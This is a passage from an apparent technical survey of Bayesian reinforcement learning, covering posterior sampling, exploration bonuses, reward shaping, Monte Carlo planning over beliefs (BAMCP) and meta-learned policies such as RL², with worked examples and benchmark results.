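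This method gives the exact answer for Sam, because the only unknown is the effect of a party on a healthy Sam, and a sick Sam should relax under any belief. In larger problems, the agent ignores what it could learn about other states during an excursion, and if it will never return to its present state, the method assigns no value to information. Duff and Barto published the method without experiments.

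### Posterior sampling

The agent can draw one candidate environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and act as if that one were true, instead of averaging over all of them. Thompson (1933) proposed this idea for bandits, and *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) applied it to MDPs. The agent draws an environment from the posterior, solves it, and follows the resulting policy for a whole trial before drawing again. Strens kept each draw for a whole trial to make exploration consistent. An agent that redraws at every step may set out for a distant state and turn back halfway.

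One of Strens's tests, called Chain, has five states in a row. Moving forward gives no reward until the agent reaches the last state, where each further forward move gives a reward of 10. The other action gives a reward of 2 and returns the agent to the start. With probability 0.2, the agent's chosen action has the effect of the other action. Posterior sampling collected an average total reward of 3,158 over the first 1,000 steps and 3,611 over the next 1,000, close to the optimal policy's 3,677. Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions directly, stayed near 1,600 when it explored by making occasional random moves.

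Strens showed by experiment that the method worked. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a limit on how much it can lose. The agent acts in episodes of τ steps and draws a new environment at the start of each. After T steps in total, in an environment with S states and A actions, its expected regret is at most proportional to

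τS √(AT log(SAT)).

The expectation is taken over the prior as well as over chance, and regret averaged this way is called *Bayesian regret*. The result holds for any prior, as long as the true environment is drawn from it. The average loss per step tends to zero as T grows.

The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true environment and the sampled one have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable return is on average the same in both. The expected regret of an episode therefore equals the expected difference between the return of the agent's policy in the sampled environment and its return in the true one. If this difference is large, the agent is visiting states and trying actions that it has misjudged, and the new data will correct its belief.

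Osband and colleagues tested posterior sampling on RiverSwim, a row of six states in which the agent can drift downstream to a small reward or swim against the current towards a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps, divided into episodes of 20, posterior sampling had a total regret of about 69, compared with about 1,260 for UCRL2, which plans for the most favourable environment consistent with the data.

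The bound relies on episodes that start afresh, which limit the damage from a bad draw to τ steps. Where nothing resets the process, Osband and colleagues had the agent redraw whenever the number of visits to some state–action pair had doubled. This also worked well on RiverSwim, with a regret of 106 against 3,640, but in RiverSwim the agent can always swim back upstream after a mistake. If one candidate environment contains a trap and another does not, a single draw of the harmless one may be enough to send the agent into the trap permanently.

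Even without traps, posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal, and Osband and colleagues say that it doesn't approximate the Bayes-optimal policy either. If Sam starts with an even prior and redraws every weekend, the expected return is 32.87, hardly better than never partying. Sam sometimes relaxes on early weekends when a test would be worthwhile, and later still parties now and then when the evidence is already against it. This persistence helps in the long run because, in the mild environment, Sam keeps trying parties until the belief settles on the truth, whereas a Bayes-optimal Sam with the same prior gives up on them forever with probability 1/4.

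Posterior sampling also never takes an action solely to gain information, so the agent experiments only as a by-product of trying policies that might be the best. It takes only actions that are optimal in the environment it has drawn, and someone who knew the environment would have no reason to pay to learn about it. In Ray's game with the two mice, at a probability of 0.3 for mouse 1, the best plan was to pay to watch once, and the expected cost of that plan was 3.04. Under posterior sampling, he would draw a mouse and name it without watching. Naming mouse 1 costs 3.5 on average and naming mouse 2 costs 4.8, so his expected cost would be 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 4.8 = 4.41.

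### Posterior sampling with language models

Posterior sampling needs only three operations: updating a belief, drawing a candidate environment from it, and acting well in that environment. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used a large language model, a program trained on text that produces text in reply, for each operation. The belief is a written description of what the agent knows and how sure it is. In the word game Wordle, it describes which five-letter words are still possible, and a draw is one plausible target word. Using language models extends posterior sampling to tasks for which nobody could write down a table of transition probabilities.

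This agent had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents in Wordle and in a task of finding a three-digit code, although none of its instructions told it to explore. It was also tested on a five-armed bandit in which one arm gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. When the sampling model's randomness was increased, the agent had lower regret over 100 steps than ordinary posterior sampling. At lower settings, the model often produced hypotheses that favoured whichever arm had given the most reward so far. These hypotheses are not a fair sample of the belief, and the agent's behaviour drifts towards certainty equivalence.

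Highly random environments were harder. On a RiverSwim cut down to three states, regret kept growing at a constant rate with GPT-4o, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, matched ordinary posterior sampling. On a longer river, the planning errors came back. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible faults with probabilities. The true fault was sometimes missing from the list, and updating could not add it. Once Arumugam and Griffiths made sure that the list contained the true fault, the agent far outperformed the other designs. The models of 2026 are much stronger than the ones in these tests, so they may not have the same planning failures, but an incomplete prior would be a problem for any model.

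### Exploration bonuses

A designer can also keep certainty equivalence and change the rewards. In the algorithm of Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, the agent solves the average MDP, but with the reward

R(s, a) + β / (1 + n(s, a)).

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, plus the prior counts, and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent holds its belief fixed while it plans, so it again has to solve only one ordinary MDP at each step.

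The bonus shrinks as 1/n because, with Dirichlet counts, one more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. This limits how much the agent could gain by revising its belief. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of H steps, Kolter and Ng showed that a bonus with β = 2H² always covers that gain. The agent therefore never values a situation below its Bayes-optimal value, and the overestimate fades as the counts grow. So, with high probability, the agent comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but roughly SAH⁶/ε² steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

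A policy can be close to Bayes-optimal and still fall short of the best policy for the true environment. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and another always gives slightly less than 3/4. After n tries, the observed average of the first option typically misses 3/4 by an amount proportional to 1/√n. A bonus of β/n shrinks faster than that, so an unlucky run can lower the average by more than the bonus adds. The agent then switches to the sure option, learns nothing more about the risky one, and never goes back. Kolter and Ng proved that for every bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is an environment in which, with probability above 0.15, the agent falls short of the optimal policy by a fixed amount on an unlimited number of steps.

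The Bayes-optimal policy has the same weakness, if it is a weakness. Sam gives up on parties after a bad start because, under Sam's belief, the expected loss from another party outweighs the value of the information, even though the environment may be mild. An agent must keep experimenting beyond that point to be sure of eventually finding the best policy. Algorithms with a 1/√n bonus do this, but they require much more exploration.

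On the Chain problem, Kolter and Ng tuned β separately for their bonus and for a 1/√n bonus, and theirs earned more reward. Their method did best with β = 2.5. Their proof uses β = 72 when H = 6, and that value made the agent explore far too much. The theorem therefore applies to a much larger bonus than the one that performed well.

### Bonuses as reward shaping

A bonus can also reward the wrong thing, as with the agent that ends up watching random static. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, used the BAMDP to explain when this happens. They split the value of a hyperstate into two parts. Let h be the history so far, which determines the belief, and h₀ the history at the start. Then

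V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀).

The bracketed part is the *value of information*, which is how much the agent's experience changes its expected return from state s. The last term, the *value of opportunity*, is the state's value to an agent that had learned nothing. A good bonus tracks one or both. Watching static produces many prediction errors but increases neither value.

A healthy Sam with an even prior has an expected return of 33.44. One party that goes well raises it to 36.71, so the value of that information is about 3.3. After a party that goes badly, and once Sam has recovered, the expected return is 32.81, so the value of the information is about −0.6, which is negative because the news was bad. The two results are equally likely, so Sam would gain about 1.3 on average by seeing the result of a party for free.

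Lidayan and colleagues then asked which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Choose any function φ that scores histories, such as the number of different states visited, and set the bonus at each step to

γφ(new history) − φ(old history).

In the discounted sum of these bonuses, the scores cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −φ(h₀) as long as φ is bounded. Every policy gets this same constant, so the bonus can speed up learning without changing which policy is Bayes-optimal. Lidayan and colleagues proved this, and also proved the converse, that any bonus that preserves the Bayes-optimal policy in every problem must have this form. Their result extends a 1999 theorem by Ng and others about bonuses that depend only on the physical state.

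They tested the result with a program that learned a strategy for playing two-armed bandits. One arm paid with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and each game lasted ten pulls. They first used a bonus equal to the number of pulls of whichever arm had paid first. The program learned to stick with that arm even when it was the worse one. When they used the same count as φ, the program learned faster than without a bonus and still reached the optimal strategy.

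Most agents learn a policy for a single MDP, and for them the proof needs the stronger condition that φ is bounded and never decreases during training. In Mountain Car, a standard test, a car must build momentum by first driving up the slope opposite the goal. A bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When φ was instead based on the greatest distance so far, the agent reached the goal sooner than with no bonus.

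### Weighting the reward by uncertainty

Adding a bonus to an estimated reward has another drawback, because early in learning the estimate itself is unreliable. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, published a method in December 2025 that replaces the sum with a weighted average:

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × E.

E measures how strongly the candidate environments disagree about a state and action, and P is E divided by its largest possible value. An agent that knows little about an action seeks information and mostly ignores the estimated reward. As the disagreement shrinks, the agent relies increasingly on the estimated reward.

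Unlike Kolter and Ng, Ma and Lee compare their agent with the optimal policy for the true environment. They require a prior under which E shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is just slow enough that Kolter and Ng's negative result does not apply. For a class of such priors, they prove that regret grows at the lowest possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, once T is large enough. They prove a similar result for the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε below the optimum.

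Their experiments include Chain and Loop, another of Strens's tests. Loop has two circular routes of five steps each. One gives a reward of 1 per lap, and the other gives 2, but only if the agent takes the right action five times in a row. The table shows the average reward over the first 1,000 steps, with Strens's figures for the optimal policy.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 3,677 | 400 |
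| Certainty equivalence | 3,078 | 233 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

An agent that always took the poorer route would earn 200 on Loop, so the score of 233 suggests that certainty equivalence usually got stuck on that route. The top scores are close together. On Chain, an older bonus based on the variance of the belief scored 3,465, which is within the margin of error of EUBRL's result. The figures for posterior sampling are identical to those Strens published in 2000.

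The methods differ more clearly on larger problems. In DeepSea, a grid where the agent must make a long series of correct moves before it receives any large reward, posterior sampling fell behind as the grid grew. In the version with random rewards and transitions, EUBRL needed fewer steps than the other methods, and with a prior that encouraged exploration it solved the problem in every run.

All of this depends on a prior that reflects how little is known about the environment. Ma and Lee constructed a two-armed bandit and a prior concentrated on wrong values for its arms. E is then close to zero from the start, and with high probability the agent keeps choosing the worse arm indefinitely. Kolter and Ng had seen a milder form of this problem on Chain, where a strong but mistaken prior shrank the bonus and left the agent planning with a poor model.

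## 2002 to 2014: approximating the full plan

In the doctoral thesis *Optimal learning* (2002), Duff kept the whole planning problem, part of which the simpler rules skip, and looked for ways to approximate its solution with less computation. The name "Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process" comes from Duff, who had already used it in the subtitle of *Monte-Carlo Algorithms for the Improvement of Finite-State Stochastic Controllers* (2001).

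A BAMDP is an MDP with known transition probabilities, so a computer can simulate it as often as necessary before the agent takes any real action. Duff therefore applied tools that reinforcement learning researchers had developed for MDPs too large to solve exactly. These were *Monte Carlo simulation*, which estimates an average by running many random trials, and *function approximation*, which replaces the table of values with a formula that has adjustable parameters. Duff's thesis used such tools to estimate Gittins indices and to improve policies for general BAMDPs.

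Some of these policies were *finite-state controllers*, which replace the belief with a small number of memory states. Sam's plan of partying once and then deciding needs three: "not tried yet", "party when healthy" and "never party". Duff's program simulated a controller, estimated how a small change to each parameter would affect the return, and adjusted the parameters to raise it. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* that this assumes a good policy fits into a small controller.

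### Polynomials in the unknown probabilities

Silver showed in 1963 that, for a finite list of candidate environments, the optimal value is made up of straight lines, one for each plan worth considering. *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) derives the functions that replace these lines when the unknown probabilities can have any value between 0 and 1.

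The two coins show the answer. Let p be the unknown coin's probability of heads, and suppose the agent has two flips. It flips the unknown coin first, flips it again after a head, and switches to the known coin after a tail. For a given p, this plan earns on average

p + p × p + (1 − p) × 0.55 = 0.55 + 0.45p + p².

The plan's value under a belief is the average of this polynomial over the belief. For a uniform prior it is 0.55 + 0.225 + 0.333 = 1.108, as calculated earlier. Flipping the known coin twice is worth 1.10 for every p, which is a constant polynomial. The optimal value of a belief is the highest such average among all plans, so the optimal value function is the *upper envelope* of a set of polynomials.

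Poupart and colleagues proved that this holds for any BAMDP with finitely many states, actions and remaining steps. Planning one step further means multiplying each existing polynomial by a transition probability and adding the results, which gives another polynomial.

Both the number of polynomials and the number of terms in each can grow exponentially with the horizon. The BEETLE algorithm limits both. It runs a simple policy in simulation to collect a sample of hyperstates the agent might reach, then computes one polynomial for each of these instead of for every possible belief. After each step, it replaces the new polynomial with the closest combination of a fixed set of 200 simpler functions. All of this happens before the agent starts, so the running agent only has to update its counts and look up the best action, which took less than 0.3 seconds.

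Poupart and colleagues tested BEETLE on Chain, the five-state problem that Strens used, and on a simulated system that prompts people with cognitive disabilities as they wash their hands. The system has to learn how each user responds to prompts. The table shows the average total reward over 1,000 steps and the computing time before the first step.

| Problem | Unknown parameters | Optimal | Certainty equivalence | BEETLE | Minutes |
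|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, one unknown slip probability | 1 | 3,677 | 3,642 | 3,650 | 1.9 |
| Chain, one slip probability per action | 2 | 3,677 | 3,257 | 3,648 | 2.6 |
| Chain, everything unknown | 40 | 3,677 | 3,078 | 1,754 | 32.8 |
| Handwashing, some user behaviour unknown | 8 | 1,153 | 991 | 1,082 | 55.7 |
| Handwashing, everything unknown | 270 | 1,083 | 297 | 385 | 133.6 |

BEETLE came close to the optimum on Chain with one or two unknowns, but with 40 it did far worse than certainty equivalence, because it had to prepare a single policy in advance for every environment the agent might be in. A more informative prior helped, but unevenly. As Poupart and colleagues added more prior counts in favour of the true probabilities, the score on Chain rose from 1,754 to 3,453, fell to 2,034, then rose to 3,656.

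### Planning from the current hyperstate

Most of the hyperstates that BEETLE plans for will never occur. In *forward search*, an agent instead plans only from its current hyperstate, acts, observes the result and plans again. The agent builds a tree whose branches are possible sequences of actions and results, and estimates the value of each action at the root. Ross and colleagues describe a 2005 version by Wang and others that had to solve many sampled MDPs while building the tree and was practical only for small problems. In *Learning is planning* (2012), Asmuth and Littman adapted another search method to create BFS3, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every node.

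These methods apply Bayes' rule repeatedly inside the tree. With Dirichlet counts, each update only adds 1 to a count, but with a more complicated prior it can require a long calculation. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Arthur Guez, David Silver and Peter Dayan removed these updates with an algorithm called Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP).

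BAMCP runs thousands of simulated futures from the agent's current hyperstate. Each simulation begins by drawing one candidate environment from the current belief, and that environment then generates every result in the simulation. Within the tree, the agent chooses the action with the highest score

Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a)).

Here h is the history leading to the node, Q(h, a) is the average return of earlier simulations that took action a there, and N counts visits. The constant c controls how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. This rule, the *tree policy*, comes from an existing search method called UCT. When a simulation reaches a history not yet in the tree, the program adds it as a new node and finishes the simulation with the *rollout policy*, a rule that needs less computation.

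Suppose Sam is healthy, has an even prior, and has already run ten simulations. Six began with a party and averaged a return of 34.0, and four began with relaxing and averaged 33.0. The eleventh simulation, with c = 3, goes as follows.

1. Sam draws an environment from the belief, and it happens to be the mild one.
2. The score for partying is 34.0 + 3 × √(2.303/6) = 35.86 and the score for relaxing is 33.0 + 3 × √(2.303/4) = 35.28, so the simulated Sam parties, for a reward of 10.
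3. In the mild environment Sam stays healthy with probability 0.8, and the random draw comes out healthy. The tree already has a node for this history, where the same formula leads to a second party and another reward of 10.
4. This time the draw comes out sick. No earlier simulation has had this history, so the program adds a node for it. The rollout policy takes over, still in the mild environment, until later rewards are too heavily discounted to matter. Say the rollout returns 24.
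5. The program works back up the tree. The second party returned 10 + 0.8 × 24 = 29.2, and the first returned 10 + 0.8 × 29.2 = 33.36. The average for partying at the root becomes (6 × 34.0 + 33.36)/7 = 33.91.

When planning time runs out, Sam takes the action with the highest average at the root. Sam updates the real belief only after the real weekend, and the next search starts from that updated belief.

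### Why one draw per simulation is enough

Sam's belief did not change during the eleventh simulation, even though a good first party is evidence for the mild environment. Drawing the environment only at the start of a simulation is called *root sampling*. It may seem to leave out the learning that distinguishes a BAMDP from an ordinary MDP.

The learning takes place in the tree as a whole. If 1,000 simulations start with a party, about 500 of them have drawn the mild environment, and Sam stays healthy in about 400 of those. Sam stays healthy in only about 100 of the 500 that have drawn the harsh environment. So 80% of the simulations at the node "partied, still healthy" are in the mild environment, which is the posterior probability that Bayes' rule gives. At a second party from this node, Sam stays healthy in 68% of simulations, which is the posterior predictive probability.

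Guez, Silver and Dayan proved by induction that, at every node, the share of simulations in each environment θ matches the posterior. This holds at the root because each simulation draws its environment from the current belief. Suppose it also holds at some later node, where the posterior is b(θ). After action a, a simulation in environment θ moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, θ). Among the simulations that arrive at s′, the share in environment θ is therefore proportional to b(θ) P(s′ | s, a, θ), which matches the update given by Bayes' rule.

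The proof requires that the tree policy choose actions using only the history, not the environment drawn for that simulation. If the simulated Sam knew which environment had been drawn, Sam would party in the mild one and relax in the harsh one, and the search would give the root a value of (39.47 + 32.81)/2 = 36.14. The Bayes-optimal value is lower, at 33.44, because the real Sam has to find out which environment Sam is in.

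Since BAMCP's simulations have the same distribution as simulations with explicit belief updates, the convergence proof for UCT also applies to BAMCP. With a suitable c, the estimated value at the root converges in probability to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value, where ε is the reward threshold at which the program cuts off a simulation. As a check, Guez and his co-authors compared BAMCP's choices with those from Gittins indices in bandit problems. Convergence was slow when the arms were nearly equal in value, as in one case where the correct arm was worth 10.088 and the other 10.084.

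The theorem does not bound the error after a finite number of simulations. If the best actions are in a part of the tree where most other actions lead to little reward, UCT can spend a long time searching elsewhere.

### Two ways to save time

BAMCP also uses *lazy sampling*, which draws each transition probability only when a simulation first uses it. A candidate environment for a maze with 264 states has transition probabilities for every state and action, but one simulation may visit only a few dozen states. In this maze, lazy sampling made planning 35 times faster.

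The rollout policy matters when there is time for only a few simulations. Random actions would rarely find a reward that takes many correct steps to reach. BAMCP uses Q-learning to learn a better policy from the agent's real experience. During rollouts, it takes the action that looks best about half the time and a random one otherwise. The random actions keep the rollouts from only repeating what has worked so far.

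Merging histories that lead to the same counts brought only a marginal improvement, although in theory it greatly reduces the number of hyperstates. UCT already tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths, so merging them helps little.

### Benchmark results

Guez, Silver and Dayan tested BAMCP on two grids, a maze and Loop, the two-route problem that Strens had used. In both grids, the only reward is in the corner opposite the start, and moves sometimes fail. In the maze, the agent collects up to three flags and must deliver them to a goal.

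The other algorithms compared included BFS3, Kolter and Ng's bonus, and SBOSS, an algorithm by Castro and Precup that draws several environments and combines them optimistically. The comparison also included a 1998 method by Dearden and others, which keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action instead of over environments. Its scores came from Strens, who had published them without computing times. The table gives total rewards over 1,000 steps for Loop and the small grid, 2,000 for the large grid and 20,000 for the maze.

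| Method | Loop | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965 |
| BFS3 | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 241 |
| SBOSS | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671 |
| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 185 |
| Dearden's method | 326 | – | – | 818 |
| Time limit per step (seconds) | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

BAMCP scored highest on all four, although its lead on Loop is tiny, and Ma and Lee's method later reached 395 there. The differences between the methods are clearer on the larger problems. In the maze, BFS3's upper bounds remain too high until it has expanded the tree to the depth of a solution, even if one of its simulations reaches the goal. In BAMCP, a single successful simulation raises the averages along its path, and the next simulations tend to follow that path. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues attribute much of BAMCP's success to this learning from rollouts.

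The competing algorithms also needed tuning. Kolter and Ng's bonus did best with a different β in each problem, while BAMCP used c = 3 throughout and did about as well with 0.5, 1 or 5. BAMCP also improved when it had more time, but SBOSS got worse as it sampled more environments, because combining them made it too optimistic.

### A grid without end

The last experiment used an infinite two-dimensional grid. Each column i has a hidden number pᵢ, each row j has a hidden number qⱼ, and the cell where they cross contains a reward of 1 with probability pᵢqⱼ. The agent can take each reward only once. Finding several rewards in row j suggests that qⱼ is high and that the row contains more rewards, so each observation tells the agent something about infinitely many unvisited cells.

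Certainty equivalence and posterior sampling, in their usual form, require solving a whole MDP, and this one has infinitely many states. Earlier forward searches could handle the states but not the belief. The hidden numbers multiply each other, so the posterior has no simple formula, and a program has to approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a lengthy random-sampling procedure. The earlier searches would have had to run it at every node of the tree. BAMCP needs it only at the root, and with lazy sampling each simulation draws only a finite part of the grid.

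Over the first 200 steps, BAMCP collected more reward when it had more time to plan, and more with the correct prior than with one that swapped the settings for rows and columns. The only other policy in the comparison moved at random. Nobody knows the Bayes-optimal policy for this grid, so the experiment doesn't show how close BAMCP came to it.

### Rich priors

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, asked whether full planning is worth the computation when the prior is more realistic than a table of independent counts. Earlier researchers who used complex priors had mostly paired them with posterior sampling, because it took little computation.

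They first showed how badly that combination can go wrong. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in one candidate environment, which has a probability of 0.9, and a loss of 100 in the other, while declining gives 0. A posterior-sampling agent draws the good environment 90% of the time and takes the action, for an expected reward of 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100) = −8.19. A Bayes-optimal agent declines. The gap between the two agents has no limit, because the posterior-sampling agent takes the action just as often when the loss is larger.

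Their main test used a public dataset of 8,124 mushrooms from 23 species, with 22 recorded attributes such as colour and smell. The agent sees one mushroom at a time and either eats or ignores it. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for ignoring either kind. Just over half are edible, so eating one at random gives an average reward of about −4.6. The agent learns whether a mushroom is poisonous only by eating it.

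Under the prior, mushrooms came in an unknown number of types, each with its own typical attributes and its own chance of being poisonous. The dataset was not produced this way, so the prior was wrong. BAMCP still achieved a positive return over 150 steps, starting with no data. Posterior sampling with the same prior did worse. It improved greatly when the agent was given 5 or 15 labelled mushrooms at the start, but BAMCP still did better with the same examples.

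The swapped prior in the infinite grid encoded specific false assumptions about where rewards lie. The mushroom prior was based only on the assumption that similar mushrooms tend to be alike in whether they are poisonous, and left the number and nature of the types open. Such a prior can be wrong about how the data arose and still give useful predictions.

In a second set of tests, the prior was exactly right. The agent faced a series of small tasks, each with a few visible clues and three arms to pull, and it could skip any task. An arm gave 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, all equally likely at first, for an average of −0.8. Pulling arms was therefore worthwhile only if the agent could apply what it learned to later tasks of the same type. BAMCP explored and earned a positive reward when there were few types, but when almost every task was of a new type, it skipped most of them and ended with a reward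 close to zero.

Posterior sampling lost reward by pulling too many arms. In a completely unfamiliar task, it draws a positive value for at least one of the three arms with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. It then pulls that arm, even though the pull loses 0.8 on average and provides almost no information that is useful later.

Guez and colleagues left open which problems justify the computing time. In a bandit with γ close to 1, for example, Gittins indices are hard to compute and many simpler rules do almost as well. In their own tests, mistakes lost a lot of reward and early rewards counted for more, which favours an agent that considers how much reward it could lose by exploring before it explores.

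### When the physical state is hidden too

The agent can see its physical state in all of these problems, but a doctor sees symptoms and not the illness, and may also be unsure how the illness responds to treatment. Ross and colleagues extended the BAMDP to this case, creating the *Bayes-adaptive POMDP*. An agent that can't see its state doesn't know which transition took place, so it doesn't know which count to increase. Each possible sequence of hidden states implies a different set of counts, so the belief becomes a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions, and the number of components grows with every step. Ross and colleagues treated the physical state and the counts together as one hidden state, and proved that a finite version of the model can approximate the optimal value as closely as desired. Root sampling fits this setting well, since it originated in a 2010 planning algorithm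 for POMDPs. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato applied that algorithm to Bayes-adaptive POMDPs in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018). Katt, Nguyen and colleagues solved much larger problems in *BADDr* (2022) by representing the unknown rules with neural networks.

### Goals written in temporal logic

Rewards in an MDP depend on the current state and action, which makes some goals awkward to express. A robot might have to visit three rooms in a fixed order, or return to two places repeatedly without ever entering a third. *Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for such goals, with operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". Hau and Abate adapted BAMCP to such goals in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (September 2026).

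Their program translates the formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine whose state records how much of the task the agent has completed. They add this state to the hyperstate, so each node in the search tree consists of the physical state, the belief and the progress so far. They keep root sampling and the tree policy from BAMCP, and in problems with finitely many states they also keep Dirichlet counts and learned rollouts. For continuous states, the belief is a set of probabilities over several neural networks that each predict what happens next, as in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which plans with models learned from fixed data.

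They also end a simulation with a value of 0 if it reaches an automaton state from which the agent can no longer complete the task. Because the main reward comes only when the agent completes the task or one round of it, they add a smaller reward for intermediate progress. Lidayan and colleagues showed that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

Hau and Abate compared their agent with one that has the same kind of goal but learns action values without a model or a belief. Both had to move around a slippery 10 × 10 grid. Each table cell gives the test result and the number of training episodes needed to reach it.

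| Task | Bayes-adaptive agent | Agent without a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one target | 99.3%, 200 episodes | 98.1%, 200 episodes |
| Reach two targets in order and avoid unsafe cells | 99.4%, 75 episodes | 96.8%, 125 episodes |
| Reach three targets in order | 99.8%, 75 episodes | 99.5%, 125 episodes |
| Visit two targets again and again | 4.5 rounds, 300 episodes | 3.9 rounds, 400 episodes |

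On two tasks that required balancing a pole on a moving cart, both agents achieved perfect scores, but the Bayes-adaptive agent needed 27 to 28% fewer episodes. Its advantage is therefore mainly that it learns faster.

Ordinary BAMCP completed the three-target task only 7.8% of the time after the same 75 episodes, as expected, since without the automaton state its search has no record of which targets the agent has already visited. Without the reward for intermediate progress, the new agent succeeded 5.7% of the time after 75 episodes and needed 175 episodes to reach its usual level.

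The final experiment tested safety during training. After each search, the agent used its model to estimate the probability that the chosen action would lead straight into an unsafe cell. If this was above a threshold, it took the second-best action instead. Over 40 episodes of the two-target task, the check reduced the average number of violations from 21.5 to 18.7. Over the first ten episodes, the average was 8.2 with the check and 8.1 without it. The check relies on the agent's model, which contains little information early in training about which moves are dangerous.

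## 2016 to 2026: neural networks trained to carry the belief

BAMCP runs a new search before every action, and its designer has to supply a prior and a way to sample environments from the posterior. From 2016 onwards, researchers moved this work into a training phase. They trained a neural network with memory on many sampled environments, then fixed its weights. In a new environment, the network updates its memory after each observation and outputs an action, without any search or explicit use of Bayes' rule. This is a form of *meta-learning*, because training produces a policy that adapts to each new environment.

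The memory usually comes from a *recurrent* neural network. At every step, the network computes a new internal state from the latest observation and its previous state, and uses the new state to choose an action. A Bayesian agent similarly computes a new belief from the latest observation and its previous belief. With the right training, the network's internal state comes to function as the belief.

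### Why average return is enough

The training program draws an environment θ with probability p(θ), runs the network in it for a set number of steps, and adjusts the weights w to increase the return. It then draws another environment and clears the network's memory. If G(h) is the return of a complete history h, training maximizes

J(w) = Σ_θ p(θ) Σₕ P(h | θ, w) G(h) = Σₕ G(h) [ Σ_θ p(θ) P(h | θ, w) ].

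The expression in brackets is the probability of h for someone who doesn't know which environment the program drew. It is a product over steps, where each step contributes the probability that the network chooses the action and the posterior predictive probability of the next state, with p as the prior and the earlier part of h as the data. J(w) is therefore the expected return in the BAMDP whose prior is the training distribution. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes this return, so training approaches that policy if it succeeds.

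Root sampling works in BAMCP for the same reason, and the proof here also requires that the network receive only the history, not the identity of the environment.

Suppose we train a network to act for Sam, with half of the runs in the mild environment and half in the harsh one. A network without memory can respond only to whether Sam is healthy, and its best policy is to always relax, which earns an average return of 32.81. If it can remember the result of the first party, it can reach 33.32. To reach the Bayes-optimal 33.44, it has to keep track of k, the number of healthy outcomes minus the number of sick ones. We don't have to program k or Bayes' rule into the network, because the weights with the highest average return make its internal state depend on k.

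### RL²

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) wanted to reduce the experience that deep reinforcement learning needed. An agent of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of play to master an Atari game, whereas a human needed about two hours. The researchers attributed the difference largely to the lack of a good prior and proposed to learn one from data. The name refers to two levels of reinforcement learning: a slow algorithm adjusts a network's weights over many environments, and the network's changing internal state acts as a fast algorithm within each one.

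The network receives the current state, the last action and reward, and a signal that marks the end of an episode. It acts in the same environment for several episodes and keeps its internal state between them. Training maximizes the total reward over these episodes, so exploring in the first can be worthwhile if it increases the reward in later ones.

The first tests used bandits in which each arm's probability of giving a reward of 1 came from a uniform distribution. The table shows average total rewards over 1,000 new bandits.

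| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Posterior sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² could outscore the Gittins index because the index is optimal for infinite-horizon discounted problems, while these games had a fixed number of pulls, and because the experiments used approximate index values. In the largest problem, RL² scored well below the index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins policy's choices, and it matched that policy's score. The network was therefore capable of the better strategy, but the reinforcement learning algorithm had not found it.

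Results on random MDPs with ten states and five actions followed the same pattern. Over ten episodes of ten steps, RL² earned an average total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for Kolter and Ng's bonus and 138.1 for posterior sampling. Over 100 episodes it earned 1,914, behind posterior sampling's 1,940. Ten episodes provide too little data to learn the rules of such an environment, and Duan and colleagues suggest that RL² did well in the shorter runs because it had learned to start exploiting sooner.

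In the last test, the network had to find a target in a maze using only images from inside the maze. It trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each. In new mazes of the same size, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using information from the first. Sometimes, however, it did not retain the target's location and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied widely between runs.

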